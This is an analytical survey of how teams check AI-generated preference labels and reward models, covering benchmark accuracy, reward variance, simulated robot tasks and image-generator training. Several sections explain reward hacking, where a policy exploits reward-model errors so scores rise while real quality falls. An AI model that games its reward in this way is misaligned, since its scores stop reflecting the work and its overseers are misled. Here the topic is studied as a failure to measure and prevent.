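In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues used no preference labels in training. They froze Qwen3-VL and trained only a small set of weights (2,048 numbers in the smallest version) that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. Most training examples paired a real web caption with a damaged copy, for example one that changed a red fence to a blue one. They used human-labelled pairs from one benchmark, but only to choose which internal layer to read.

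The 32B version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, and was about level with GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench and its successor. Most of the relevant knowledge was already in Qwen3-VL, so the score would not prove that the training labels were good, although a team that had reached it with a million AI labels would probably have thought so. To find out what a set of labels contributes, a team needs a control, such as the same model trained on damaged captions.

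The results of a controlled comparison between label sets can still depend on the training method. With Qwen3-VL frozen, training on 15,000 damaged captions gave accuracy several points higher than training on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset built with AI feedback. Training the whole model raised accuracy with the RLAIF-V pairs by 11 points, so a team that tested them only with the model frozen would have underrated those labels.

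The total scores also obscure large differences between categories. On Multimodal RewardBench's social bias questions, the 2B version scored 99.8% and the 8B version 18.7% after the same training, because the 2B version had come to favour the length of the correct answers and the 8B version the opposite. This put the 2B version ahead overall, although it did worse on the five categories that the researchers use for comparisons.

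In another experiment, they split a set of damaged captions in half by how easily CLIP could detect the damage, and trained a reward model on each half. The two models scored almost the same on those five categories, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second model did better on questions about invented details (78.4% to 72.0%) but worse on reasoning questions (56.8% to 63.4%). Liu and colleagues similarly found, among 31 open reward models for text, that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't reliably improve results on newer tests.

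### Does accuracy predict the policy?

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly because a policy will train on its scores. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how closely the two are linked. Nobody can write down the true human reward, so they used reward models in its place:

1. They trained ten reward models on text preferences, with a different share of the labels flipped at random for each.
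2. They treated one model's scores as the true reward and measured how often each of the other nine ranked pairs the same way. Each of the ten took a turn as the true reward, which gave 90 combinations.
3. They optimised a chatbot against every model in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The other method was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
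4. They calculated how much of the possible improvement in true reward each imperfect model had delivered.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh, but models with similar accuracy did produce quite different policies. The errors were random flips, so the experiment doesn't show how well accuracy predicts results when a judge has a consistent bias.

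### How a policy finds the reward model's mistakes

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both search for outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some of these outputs are good, but others score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. Searching harder finds more of these wrongly scored outputs, a problem called over-optimization or reward hacking.

In the simplest case, the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Wen and colleagues solve this case numerically, but their equations reduce to a short formula. If the reward model ranks a share a of random pairs correctly, then

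real share of a gain in score = sin²[π(a − ½)]

At 60% accuracy, about 10% of an apparent gain in the score is real. The real share rises to half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. In this model, the true reward still rises, but more slowly than the score.

Systematic errors can do much more harm than random noise. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly, except that it gives its highest score to one kind of terrible answer, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the policy's answers. The reward model is 99.8% accurate on random pairs of the policy's answers, but best-of-16 sampling would pick a terrible answer for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 would for 63%.

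Reinforcement learning can do the same by changing the policy. If the terrible answers score 10β above all the others, the best policy for the KL-penalised objective produces them 96% of the time. A test set collected before training would contain hardly any of them.

In some of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the true reward barely fell as they optimised harder. In others, it fell with almost every reward model, although the accuracies were similar. When Wang and colleagues trained the image generator Qwen-Image with reward models that output only a number, the pictures also became visibly worse while their scores kept rising. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that image rewards usually measure one aspect of quality, such as beauty or the match to the prompt, so the policy can score well while the other aspects get worse.

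### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gave ten answers scores from 0.501 to 0.510, in the correct order, would be 100% accurate. But reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards answers that score above the policy's average score, and gaps this small would provide a very weak training signal.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to improve a policy by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. Cutting it by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes that lower bound ten times as high, however accurate the reward model is.

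They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs written by the policy and pairs from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM chose the better answer in each pair. They also made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. Since multiplying every score by a constant would change the variance, they first put all the models' scores on the same scale.

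| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Although the compressed reward was perfectly accurate, it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the policies trained with imperfect models stopped improving sooner, and some got worse.

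After one epoch, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. A measure that combined variance and accuracy reached 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. When they tried four public reward models on several policies, the one with the highest variance produced the biggest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

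Reward variance might also explain the policy results in *EditScore*. Scores from the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels had a standard deviation of 2.87, compared with 2.53 for the one trained on GPT-5's. The image editor trained with the higher-variance reward model did slightly better, scoring 6.38 against 6.29 when GPT-4.1 was the evaluator and 5.83 against 5.77 when GPT-5 was. Luo and colleagues conclude that variance can matter more than the judge's accuracy, but two policies with such similar scores are weak evidence.

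Random label errors can cause this problem too, because they shrink reward gaps. Rescaling the scores wouldn't fully restore the gaps, since those for clear preferences shrink the most. An accuracy test wouldn't detect the shrinkage. But best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

### Tests that predict the policy better

*RewardBench 2* (2025) makes the accuracy test harder. The reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, on prompts that are mostly new and written by people. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling on other tasks.

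For PPO, benchmark scores predicted the quality of the policy only roughly. In 17 training runs, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they had started from the same family of models as the policy and trained on similar prompts. Reward models that didn't meet these conditions gave much worse results, including some with top scores. A team comparing sets of labels should therefore start each reward model from the policy's own base model.

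*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer, and checks their reasons as well as their verdicts. In one example, someone has frozen during a presentation. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but it does so because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

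Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each correct verdict, then checked whether the reward model's explanation gave the same main reasons. The "fidelity score" counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, two reward models had almost the same accuracy:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons | Fidelity score |
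|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. Across three benchmarks, policy results correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with accuracy and at 0.92 to 0.96 with the fidelity score. I expect the fidelity score's advantage to be smaller in general, because the comparison covers only a handful of reward models with very similar accuracies, and a single collapsed policy can strongly affect a correlation based on so few models. The method also needs written explanations, so it can't test a reward model that outputs only a number, but it could test the AI judge before training begins.

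*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

Another option is to test the reward model on the policy's own outputs. This could matter because, in Razin and colleagues' table, the model trained on no policy answers was the best of the five on UltraFeedback answers and the worst on the policy's. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal when they trained a reward model on a policy's own answers, which an automatic checker had marked right or wrong. It scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two models trained on damaged captions. But when they used it to pick the best of 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object fell by 5.1 points compared with the policy's default captions.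 The other two models gave no clear improvement. Some of the training labels came from the same measure of absent objects, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of mistake.

Wen and colleagues found less benefit from using the policy's own outputs. Replacing the original RewardBench answers with the policy's answers raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered the correlation between accuracy and best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers in each pair mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs contained a very good answer and a middling one, probably because training soon makes the policy's bad answers rare.

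## Policy results in simulated tasks

A team can also judge its labels by training a policy on them. If the policy performs well, the labels were presumably good enough. A weakness of this method, called downstream validation, is that a policy's performance also depends on the training method, the difficulty of the task and luck.

Simulated robot tasks are the best place to find out how much errors in AI-generated labels affect the trained policy, because the simulator can supply a reference label for every pair the AI judge compares. Researchers can then measure the judge's accuracy, train one policy on its labels and another on the reference labels, and compare how well the two policies perform.

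### Reference labels from the simulator

Most of the studies below use Meta-World, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons or pushes objects around a table. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) compare two images and prefer the one in which the object is closer to its goal position. If the object is in the same place in both, they prefer the image in which the gripper is closer to it. Other researchers prefer the state with the higher reward under Meta-World's own reward function.

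These labels are exact, but they depend on a rule that somebody chose. In an example from Müller and Kudenko, one robot has lost its grip on an object close to the goal and another holds the object firmly but further away, and either could be the better state.

The benchmark's rule has also changed. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports that a second set of reward functions replaced the original set. In one task, this changed the reward for success from about 1,200 to 10. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts two 25-step clips as tied if their total rewards differ by less than 12.5, a threshold that makes sense only on the newer scale. Two studies could therefore both train on "true" Meta-World labels that differ for some pairs.

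### RL-VLM-F

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, trained robots using only a judge's labels and a one-sentence description of each task. Their method repeats five steps:

1. The policy controls the robot, and the software stores images of the results.
2. In the analysis stage, the judge receives two randomly chosen images, describes them and compares how well each achieves the goal.
3. In the labelling stage, the judge receives its own analysis and chooses the first image, the second or neither. The researchers discard pairs with no preference.
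4. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far and gives new scores to all the stored experience.
5. The policy trains on those scores and goes on to produce new images.

Asking for the label in a single query lowered the success rate on three of the four tasks where they tried it.

The researchers tested the method on seven tasks: balancing a pole, three Meta-World tasks, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. Gemini Pro was the judge for every task except cloth folding, which it judged poorly, so they used GPT-4V for that one. In the Meta-World images, they made the robot transparent so that the judgments would focus on the object. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real robot it would require editing every image.

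The comparison runs used the same training but took their labels from each benchmark's reward function. Across five training runs with different random seeds, policies trained on the judge's labels did as well as or better than those trained on the reward function's labels on six of the seven tasks, all except the cloth task.

The judge still made many mistakes on pairs of similar images, where mistakes do little harm. When Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by how much the two images differed in true progress, the judge was generally more accurate on pairs that differed more. It was right more often than wrong on every task.

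*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this pattern with five open models. It took frames from successful attempts, where a later frame normally shows more progress, and varied the gap between them. The prompt encouraged the models to withhold a verdict when unsure.

| Frames apart | No verdict | Accuracy when the judge gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
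| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

A judge's overall accuracy depends heavily on which pairs it compares. An untrained robot moves aimlessly, so many of its early images look alike and are hard to compare. Accuracy on frames from successful attempts therefore probably overstates accuracy during training. In a simulator, researchers can avoid this overestimate by scoring the labels that the reward model trains on.

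### When the judge beats the true labels

On Sweep Into, where the robot has to push a green cube into a hole, policies trained on the judge's labels did better than policies trained on the true labels. Wang and colleagues suspect the reward function was at fault, because it rewards the robot for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it.

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the formula, in which holding the cube is worth 2 points, having it in place is worth 6, and success is worth 10. This formula scores a robot holding the cube far from the hole above one that has pushed it almost to the edge of the hole. The judge's instructions were to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole, so it should choose the second robot, and the accuracy test would count that choice as an error.

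This explanation is plausible, but Soccer has a similar bonus for grasping the ball, and there training on the judge's labels only did as well as training on the true ones. Labeling the same pairs by the cube's distance from the hole and training again would test the explanation directly.

### Potential-based shaping

In RL-VLM-F, the policy is trained only on the learned reward, so a bad reward model can train it to do the wrong task. Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, uses the learned reward only as a hint and also gives the robot a true reward of 1 for every step in which the object is at its goal and 0 otherwise. The true reward is very hard to learn from because a robot moving at random may never get the object to its goal.

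The hint uses potential-based shaping. A potential function Φ gives every state a number that represents how promising it is, and a move from state s to state s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

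F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the final state's potential is set to zero, only −Φ(first state) remains. The robot's actions can't change that number, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's expected total and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and the result also holds when the potential function changes during training.

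Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives 0.9 to a gripper hovering beside a drawer and −0.3 to an open drawer. If those scores are added to the true reward, the robot gets 0.9 per step for hovering and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for an open drawer, so the best policy is to hover. With shaping, the robot gets a bonus for reaching the hovering position but loses it when it leaves or the episode ends, so only the open drawer continues to add reward at each step.

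VLM-PBRS sets its potential function Φ to 0.9 times the sigmoid of the learned reward, which keeps Φ below the reward for reaching the goal. In theory, wrong labels can then slow the robot's learning but can't change which policy is best.

### Policies trained on poor labels

Müller and Kudenko used small models as judges because the method should tolerate errors. Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, labelled four Meta-World tasks, and Qwen3-VL-8B labelled three tasks in a simulated kitchen. To measure accuracy, they took 100 images from successful attempts at each task and had the judge compare every image with every image, in both orders. A judge that always chose the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

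| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts for the second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 | 59.4% | 81% |
| Open a window | Ovis2 | 54.7% | 94% |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 47.7% | 93% |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 48.5% | 89% |
| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% | 40% |
| Turn on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 41% |
| Flip a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% | 56% |

Ovis2 is extremely biased toward choosing the second image, but its labels were worse on some of the four tasks than on others. Judging from the counts, when it chose the first image, it was right about 90% of the time on the window task but only about a third of the time on the drawer task. Because the training pairs come in random order, its automatic choices of the second image largely cancel out, leaving a weak signal that is correct for the window task and wrong for the drawer task.

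With shaping, all five runs on the button and window tasks came close to the best possible policy within 200,000 steps. At 20 labels every 4,000 steps, the judge supplied only about 1,000 labels in that time. By the earlier formula for close pairs, 1,000 labels with 55% accuracy carry about as much information as ten correct ones. Clear-cut pairs may have helped more than this estimate implies, but the policy evidently needed little information from its labels. Shaping also helped on the kitchen tasks, but more slowly and less reliably.

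Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the learned reward directly to the true one, without shaping. This worked about as well as shaping on the window and microwave tasks, but it led to worse policies on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. Label accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the direct reward helped on the window task, where label accuracy was 54.7%, and did harm on the burner task, where it was 70.2%.

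On the drawer and door tasks, policies trained with shaping did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward alone, even though the labels were no better than chance. Someone who looked only at this result might wrongly conclude that the labels were fairly good.

### When every label is wrong

To find out how much accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the judge on the door task with a script that gave correct labels but flipped a fixed share at random. They trained 20 policies at each level of accuracy. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with a visible benefit from about 60% accuracy upwards. When most labels were wrong, the robot at first did worse than with the true reward alone, because the potential function rewarded it for moving away from the goal. But it later overtook that baseline, even when every label was wrong.

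Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping reward makes the robot explore more, even if in the wrong direction. That would help because the baseline's main problem is finding the goal at all. Baseline runs that reached the goal by chance soon learned the task, while many others earned no reward throughout training.

Another difference is that the baseline kept the last 1,000,000 steps of experience for training, while the shaping runs kept only 200,000. This might have helped or hurt the baseline, so some of the difference in results may be unrelated to the labels or the shaping.

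Results on the door task improved slightly with Ovis2's labels, but completely wrong labels also beat the baseline, so the improvement is not evidence that Ovis2's labels contained useful information.

### Equal accuracy, unequal results

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents PLARE, a method that trains policies directly on preference labels, much as DPO does for chatbots. PLARE learns from a fixed set of recordings, about half of which show a successful attempt. For each task, Gemini compared 10,000 pairs of short clips, using the first, middle and last frame of each clip.

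They also trained policies on true labels and by behaviour cloning, which imitates the recordings without using labels. The last column below shows the improvement over behaviour cloning from the judge's labels, as a share of the improvement from true labels.

| Task | Label accuracy | Success, no labels | Success, judge's labels | Success, true labels | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
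| Drawer Open | 70.0% | 61.5% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 92% |
| Sweep Into | 69.4% | 49.3% | 65.5% | 84.0% | 47% |
| Plate Slide | 80.7% | 39.1% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 109% |
| Door Open | 70.0% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 85.0% | 49% |

The labels for Drawer Open and Door Open were equally accurate, but the judge's errors barely reduced the improvement on Drawer Open and halved it on Door Open. Perhaps more of the Drawer Open errors were on near-ties. Either way, we cannot infer the accuracy of the labels from the success rates.

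On Sweep Into, the true labels led to much better results than the judge's labels, the opposite of what happened in RL-VLM-F. This shows that a judge's labels don't always do better than true labels on this task. It doesn't refute the explanation about the grasping bonus, because the two studies used different judges, training methods and data.

The judge's labels scored higher than the true labels on Plate Slide, but the difference is within the margin of error, and tuning may have contributed to it. Luu and colleagues tried four rates of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to make it less likely to memorise wrong labels. They reported the result from the best rate for each task. For true labels, they used the original method's published implementation. At the second-lowest dropout rate, the judge's labels reached 56.3%, slightly below the true labels. Gemini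 also declined to choose on 36% of the Plate Slide pairs, which probably made its accuracy on the rest look better.

### Tasks that are too easy to tell labels apart

Chen and colleagues tested judges and policies on ten tasks, including four in the video game Minecraft. For each task they used 100 image pairs, and the second image showed more progress in half of them. They counted "unsure" as a verdict that the second image was not better, so a judge that was always unsure would score 50%. One judge, Gemma 3, scored almost exactly 50% on every task. With only 100 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% interval from 60% to 78%.

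Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best judge, with reported accuracy between 70% and 91%. But the reported 87% on Soccer and 70% on the water task came from a longer prompt than the one used to train the policies. With the training prompt, its accuracy was 73% on Soccer and 58% on the water task. The 58% was measured on 100 pairs, which is too few to distinguish it from guessing.

The policies nevertheless succeeded in every evaluation on both tasks. On all six tasks outside Minecraft, VLM-AR3L, RL-VLM-F and the hand-written reward each had a 100% success rate, so success rates on these tasks can't show which method's labels were better.

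Policies sometimes succeeded even when the scores used to train them were inaccurate. CLIP's image scores put only 54% of the rope pairs and 56% of the soccer pairs in the right order, yet policies trained on them solved both tasks every time. On Drawer Open, CLIP ordered just 7% of pairs correctly, and one of the three runs still learned to open the drawer. Chen and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, which makes a run more likely to count as a success by chance.

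The Minecraft tasks are harder. In one, the player has to find a cow and milk it. With the same judge, RL-VLM-F succeeded 50% of the time and VLM-AR3L 95%, so the improvement came from the training method. VLM-AR3L adds a second reward model that compares the current image with one from 16 steps earlier and rewards progress.

VLM-AR3L also beat the 38% reached by a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward. Because that policy didn't learn from labels, the result doesn't show that the judge's labels were better than true ones. A fair comparison would require training VLM-AR3L on labels derived from the hand-written reward.

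### Controls for a policy test

A team can't infer anything about its labels from a policy's success until it knows how much label error its method tolerates on that task. A fixed-accuracy experiment like the one on the door task is a good way to find out. If labels with 60% and 90% accuracy produce equally successful policies, the team can't tell from a successful policy how accurate its labels are. The random flips in such an experiment don't reproduce a judge's systematic errors, so the result is a rough guide.

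The first control is to train on true labels for the same pairs, with the same method and settings. The difference between the two success rates shows how much the judge's errors reduce success. Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 65.1% for RL-VLM-F with a judge's labels and 51.4% for PEBBLE with true labels. This gap can't be attributed to the labels alone, because PEBBLE selected pairs by the reward model's uncertainty and RL-VLM-F selected them at random.

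Differences in method can affect a policy's success more than differences in labels. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, a script imitated the error rates of real judges on the drawer task. With the same simulated judge, changing only how the robot explored raised the final success rate from 25% to 88%.

A second control shuffles the judge's verdicts at random across the pairs. This preserves the judge's position bias and the amount of training, but the labels no longer depend on what the images show. If a policy trained on the shuffled labels does as well as one trained on the original labels, the judge's verdicts contributed nothing. Comparing against a policy trained without labels can't show this, because adding a reward model or a shaping term changes the training even when the labels are meaningless.

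Comparing against a policy trained on shuffled labels is especially important when policies learn from recordings. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies on recorded data, many with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true reward. On many datasets, the policies trained on these wrong rewards still did well, and a few beat policies trained on the true reward.

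Li and colleagues explain that policies trained this way avoid actions whose results are missing from the recordings. In one simulated task, a one-legged robot hops forward, and the recording stops when it falls. A policy trained to stay within the recorded data therefore learns not to fall, whatever the reward. Their Meta-World data had a similar effect, because failed attempts ended at a time limit while successful ones counted as lasting forever. The wrong rewards worked much less well on datasets with more varied behaviour, or where every recording had the same length.

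They recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine test, and *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* runs this test before using a dataset to study preference labels. PLARE uses a different kind of training, so the same explanation may not apply to it. Training it on shuffled labels would still show how much of its improvement over behaviour cloning came from Gemini's verdicts.

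Finally, a team needs enough seeds, particularly when each run either finds the goal or never does. Suppose 40% of runs succeed with or without the labels. With five runs in each group, the group with labels has a 17% chance of at least two more successes, which would look like an improvement of at least 40 percentage points. With 20 runs in each group, the chance of a difference that large is below 1%.

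Choosing the best of several setups after seeing the results makes false improvements more likely. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images at a time. They report that at least one of these group sizes matched or beat the other methods on every task. If all three sizes were only as good as a single rival method, the best of the three would come out ahead 75% of the time. The team should choose its setup on one set of runs and report results from another set.

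## Policy results for image and vision-language models

No simulator can supply the correct label for a generated image or a written description of a photograph, so a team has to rely on benchmarks, automatic scorers or human raters to find out whether training on AI labels worked. All three make mistakes, and some make the same mistakes as the judge that produced the labels.

### Silkie and its controls

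Li and colleagues made Silkie by training Qwen-VL-Chat, an open vision-language model, on VLFeedback with DPO. Silkie scored higher than Qwen-VL-Chat on all six of their main benchmarks. On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, the perception score rose from 1439.1 to 1539.6 out of 2,000. The cognition score, which covers tasks such as maths and code, rose from 362.5 to 397.1 out of 800.

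The researchers also trained the same model in four other ways to see whether something simpler than GPT-4V's labels would work as well. The table shows the results on MME perception and on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions that each need several skills.

| Training | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen-VL-Chat) | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| Imitating captions from another dataset, ShareGPT4V | 1527.4 | 45.9 |
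| Imitating GPT-4V's answers in VLFeedback | 1582.5 | 50.7 |
| DPO, longest answer as best | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer as best | 1210.0 | 45.9 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's labels (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 49.9 |

Choosing the longest answer lowered the perception score by about 106 points and raised the MM-Vet score by only one point. A preference for length therefore doesn't explain Silkie's gains, although some of GPT-4V's labels could still be wrong because it favoured a wordy answer.

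Always choosing GPT-4V's answer did even worse on MME. Li and colleagues explain that the model began writing detailed replies and ignored the required format, so much of the drop may have little to do with perception. This model scored about the same as the original on MM-Vet.

Both controls were probably trained on far fewer pairs than Silkie. If each instruction supplied one pair containing its longest answer, the longest-answer control had about 82,400 pairs, roughly a fifth of Silkie's 399,400. When Li and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of VLFeedback with its real labels, it scored 45.1 on MM-Vet, slightly below the original model. A control of that size might therefore have failed even with good labels.

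### Strong answers or correct labels?

Imitating GPT-4V's answers requires no preference labels, yet it beat Silkie on both benchmarks in the table, so the strong answers in the pool could account for all of Silkie's gain on these two. They don't explain its gains on MathVista and MMMU, which test reasoning about images. Silkie's score rose from 40.0 to 42.5 on MathVista and from 35.9 to 37.4 on MMMU, while imitation lowered both scores. GPT-4V's labels may have caused these gains, or DPO may damage existing skills less than imitation does.

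GPT-4V gave its own answers an average of 4.70 out of 5. The next best model got 3.95, and Qwen-VL-Chat got 3.90. If the researchers drew all 12 models equally often, one pair in six included an answer by GPT-4V. A judge that simply preferred its own style would label most of those pairs correctly if GPT-4V's answers really were better. Training the chatbot on those labels would improve it, but that improvement would be little evidence that the other five sixths of the labels were correct, since they compare two weaker models, often of similar quality.

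A better control would keep all 399,400 pairs and always prefer the answer from the model with the higher average score. These labels would reflect GPT-4V's average scores for the 12 models, but not how it scored the particular answers in each pair. If a chatbot trained on them matched Silkie, the scores for particular answers would have added no measurable benefit.

Li and colleagues also compared their AI labels with human ones by training the same chatbot separately on two sets of 1,400 examples. One was RLHF-V, a human-labelled set made to reduce invented details. For the other, they took prompts from VLFeedback and paired the highest-scoring answer to each with the lowest-scoring one. Training on the AI-labelled set improved the MME perception and MM-Vet scores and left the score for invented details about the same. Training on RLHF-V improved the score for invented details but lowered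 the MM-Vet and MME cognition scores.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labeller, because the two datasets also differ in their images, questions and answers. Li and colleagues themselves attribute RLHF-V's losses to its narrow scope. Pairing the best answer with the worst also made GPT-4V's judgments as easy as possible. Having people relabel the 1,400 VLFeedback pairs would have compared the labellers directly, and at a minute a pair it would have taken about 23 hours.

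### Six judges, one image generator

For MJ-BENCH, Chen and colleagues trained six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO, each on feedback from a different judge. Five of the judges were general vision-language models. The sixth, HPS-v2.1, is a small scoring model trained on human choices between images. People then ranked the six generators' images for 100 prompts per criterion, with 1 as the best rank.

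| Judge | Alignment accuracy, ties wrong | Alignment accuracy, ties left out | Alignment rank | Safety accuracy, ties wrong | Safety accuracy, ties left out | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 47.3% | 70.1% | 2.35 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 2.39 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.5% | 2.50 | 35.3% | 100.0% | 1.89 |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.2% | 69.0% | 2.54 | 13.1% | 95.1% | 1.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.1% | 55.9% | 2.62 | 13.4% | 78.9% | 2.10 |
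| GPT-4V | 66.1% | 67.0% | 2.68 | 26.5% | 97.6% | 1.94 |
| InternVL | 55.3% | 67.6% | 3.05 | 6.3% | 60.0% | 2.35 |

(Leaving out ties can't lower a judge's accuracy, so at least one of Claude's alignment figures must be a mistake or come from a different run.)

For alignment, the human rankings hardly agree with the accuracy scores, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the two broadly agree. HPS-v2.1 had the lowest accuracy of the six judges when ties counted as errors, but people liked its generator best. The rank correlation between accuracy and people's ranking is −0.14 with ties counted as errors and 0.31 with ties left out. For safety, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.83. With only six judges, even 0.83 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

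Accuracy without ties probably did better on safety because DPO trains only on pairs with a winner. Gemini Ultra called most of the safety pairs a tie but was right on 95% of the rest, and the generator trained on its labels ranked first.

The differences between the generators were also small. People must have given many images tied ranks for alignment, because those ranks average 2.62, and a strict ordering of six images would average 3.5. The generator trained on Gemini Ultra's feedback ranked first for alignment when all the generators started from the same random noise, but the one trained on HPS-v2.1's feedback ranked first when they started from different noise. The ranking also left out the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, so we can't tell from it whether any judge's feedback improved the images.

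### VisionPrefer's generators

Wu and colleagues compared AI labels with human ones more directly. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 by reinforcement learning, using either VP-Score, the reward model built on GPT-4 Vision's labels, or a reward model built on human labels, with the same prompts and settings. They also used DPO to train the generator directly on VisionPrefer and, separately, on each of three human-labelled datasets. Three people ranked the resulting images. In both experiments, the generator trained on GPT-4 Vision's labels won or tied more than half of its comparisons with each generator trained on human labels.

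Counting ties this way makes the result look stronger than it is. A generator that won 30% of comparisons, tied 25% and lost 45% would "win or tie" 55% of the time, even though it lost more often than it won. The raters also never saw typical images, because each generator made 64 images per prompt and a reward model picked the top three. A good reward model could therefore make up for a mediocre generator. In the DPO experiment, the prompts, the images and the number of choices changed along with the labeller.

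The safety result is much clearer. On prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, an automatic detector flagged 4.4% of the VP-Score generator's images, compared with 21.1% for the generator trained with HPS v2 and 22.3% for the one trained with PickScore. With 1,000 images, these differences are too large to be due to chance, and the detector wasn't used in the labelling. But GPT-4 Vision had scored harmlessness separately, while the two human-labelled datasets recorded only an overall choice. Human labels might have produced the same improvement if the labellers had been asked about harm.

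### The same pairs with human and AI labels

In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest to changing only the labels. They trained image generators on 5,000 human-labeled pairs from Pick-a-Pic. In another run, they kept 1,250 of the human labels and replaced the other 3,750 with labels from Qwen2.5-VL, which agreed with the human labels about 83% of the time.

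The table gives three automatic scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column is the share of test prompts on which ImageReward gave that generator's image the highest score among five generators.

| Training labels | PickScore | HPSv3 | Ranked first by ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 4.99 | 16.0% |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen | 21.71 | 5.07 | 19.4% |
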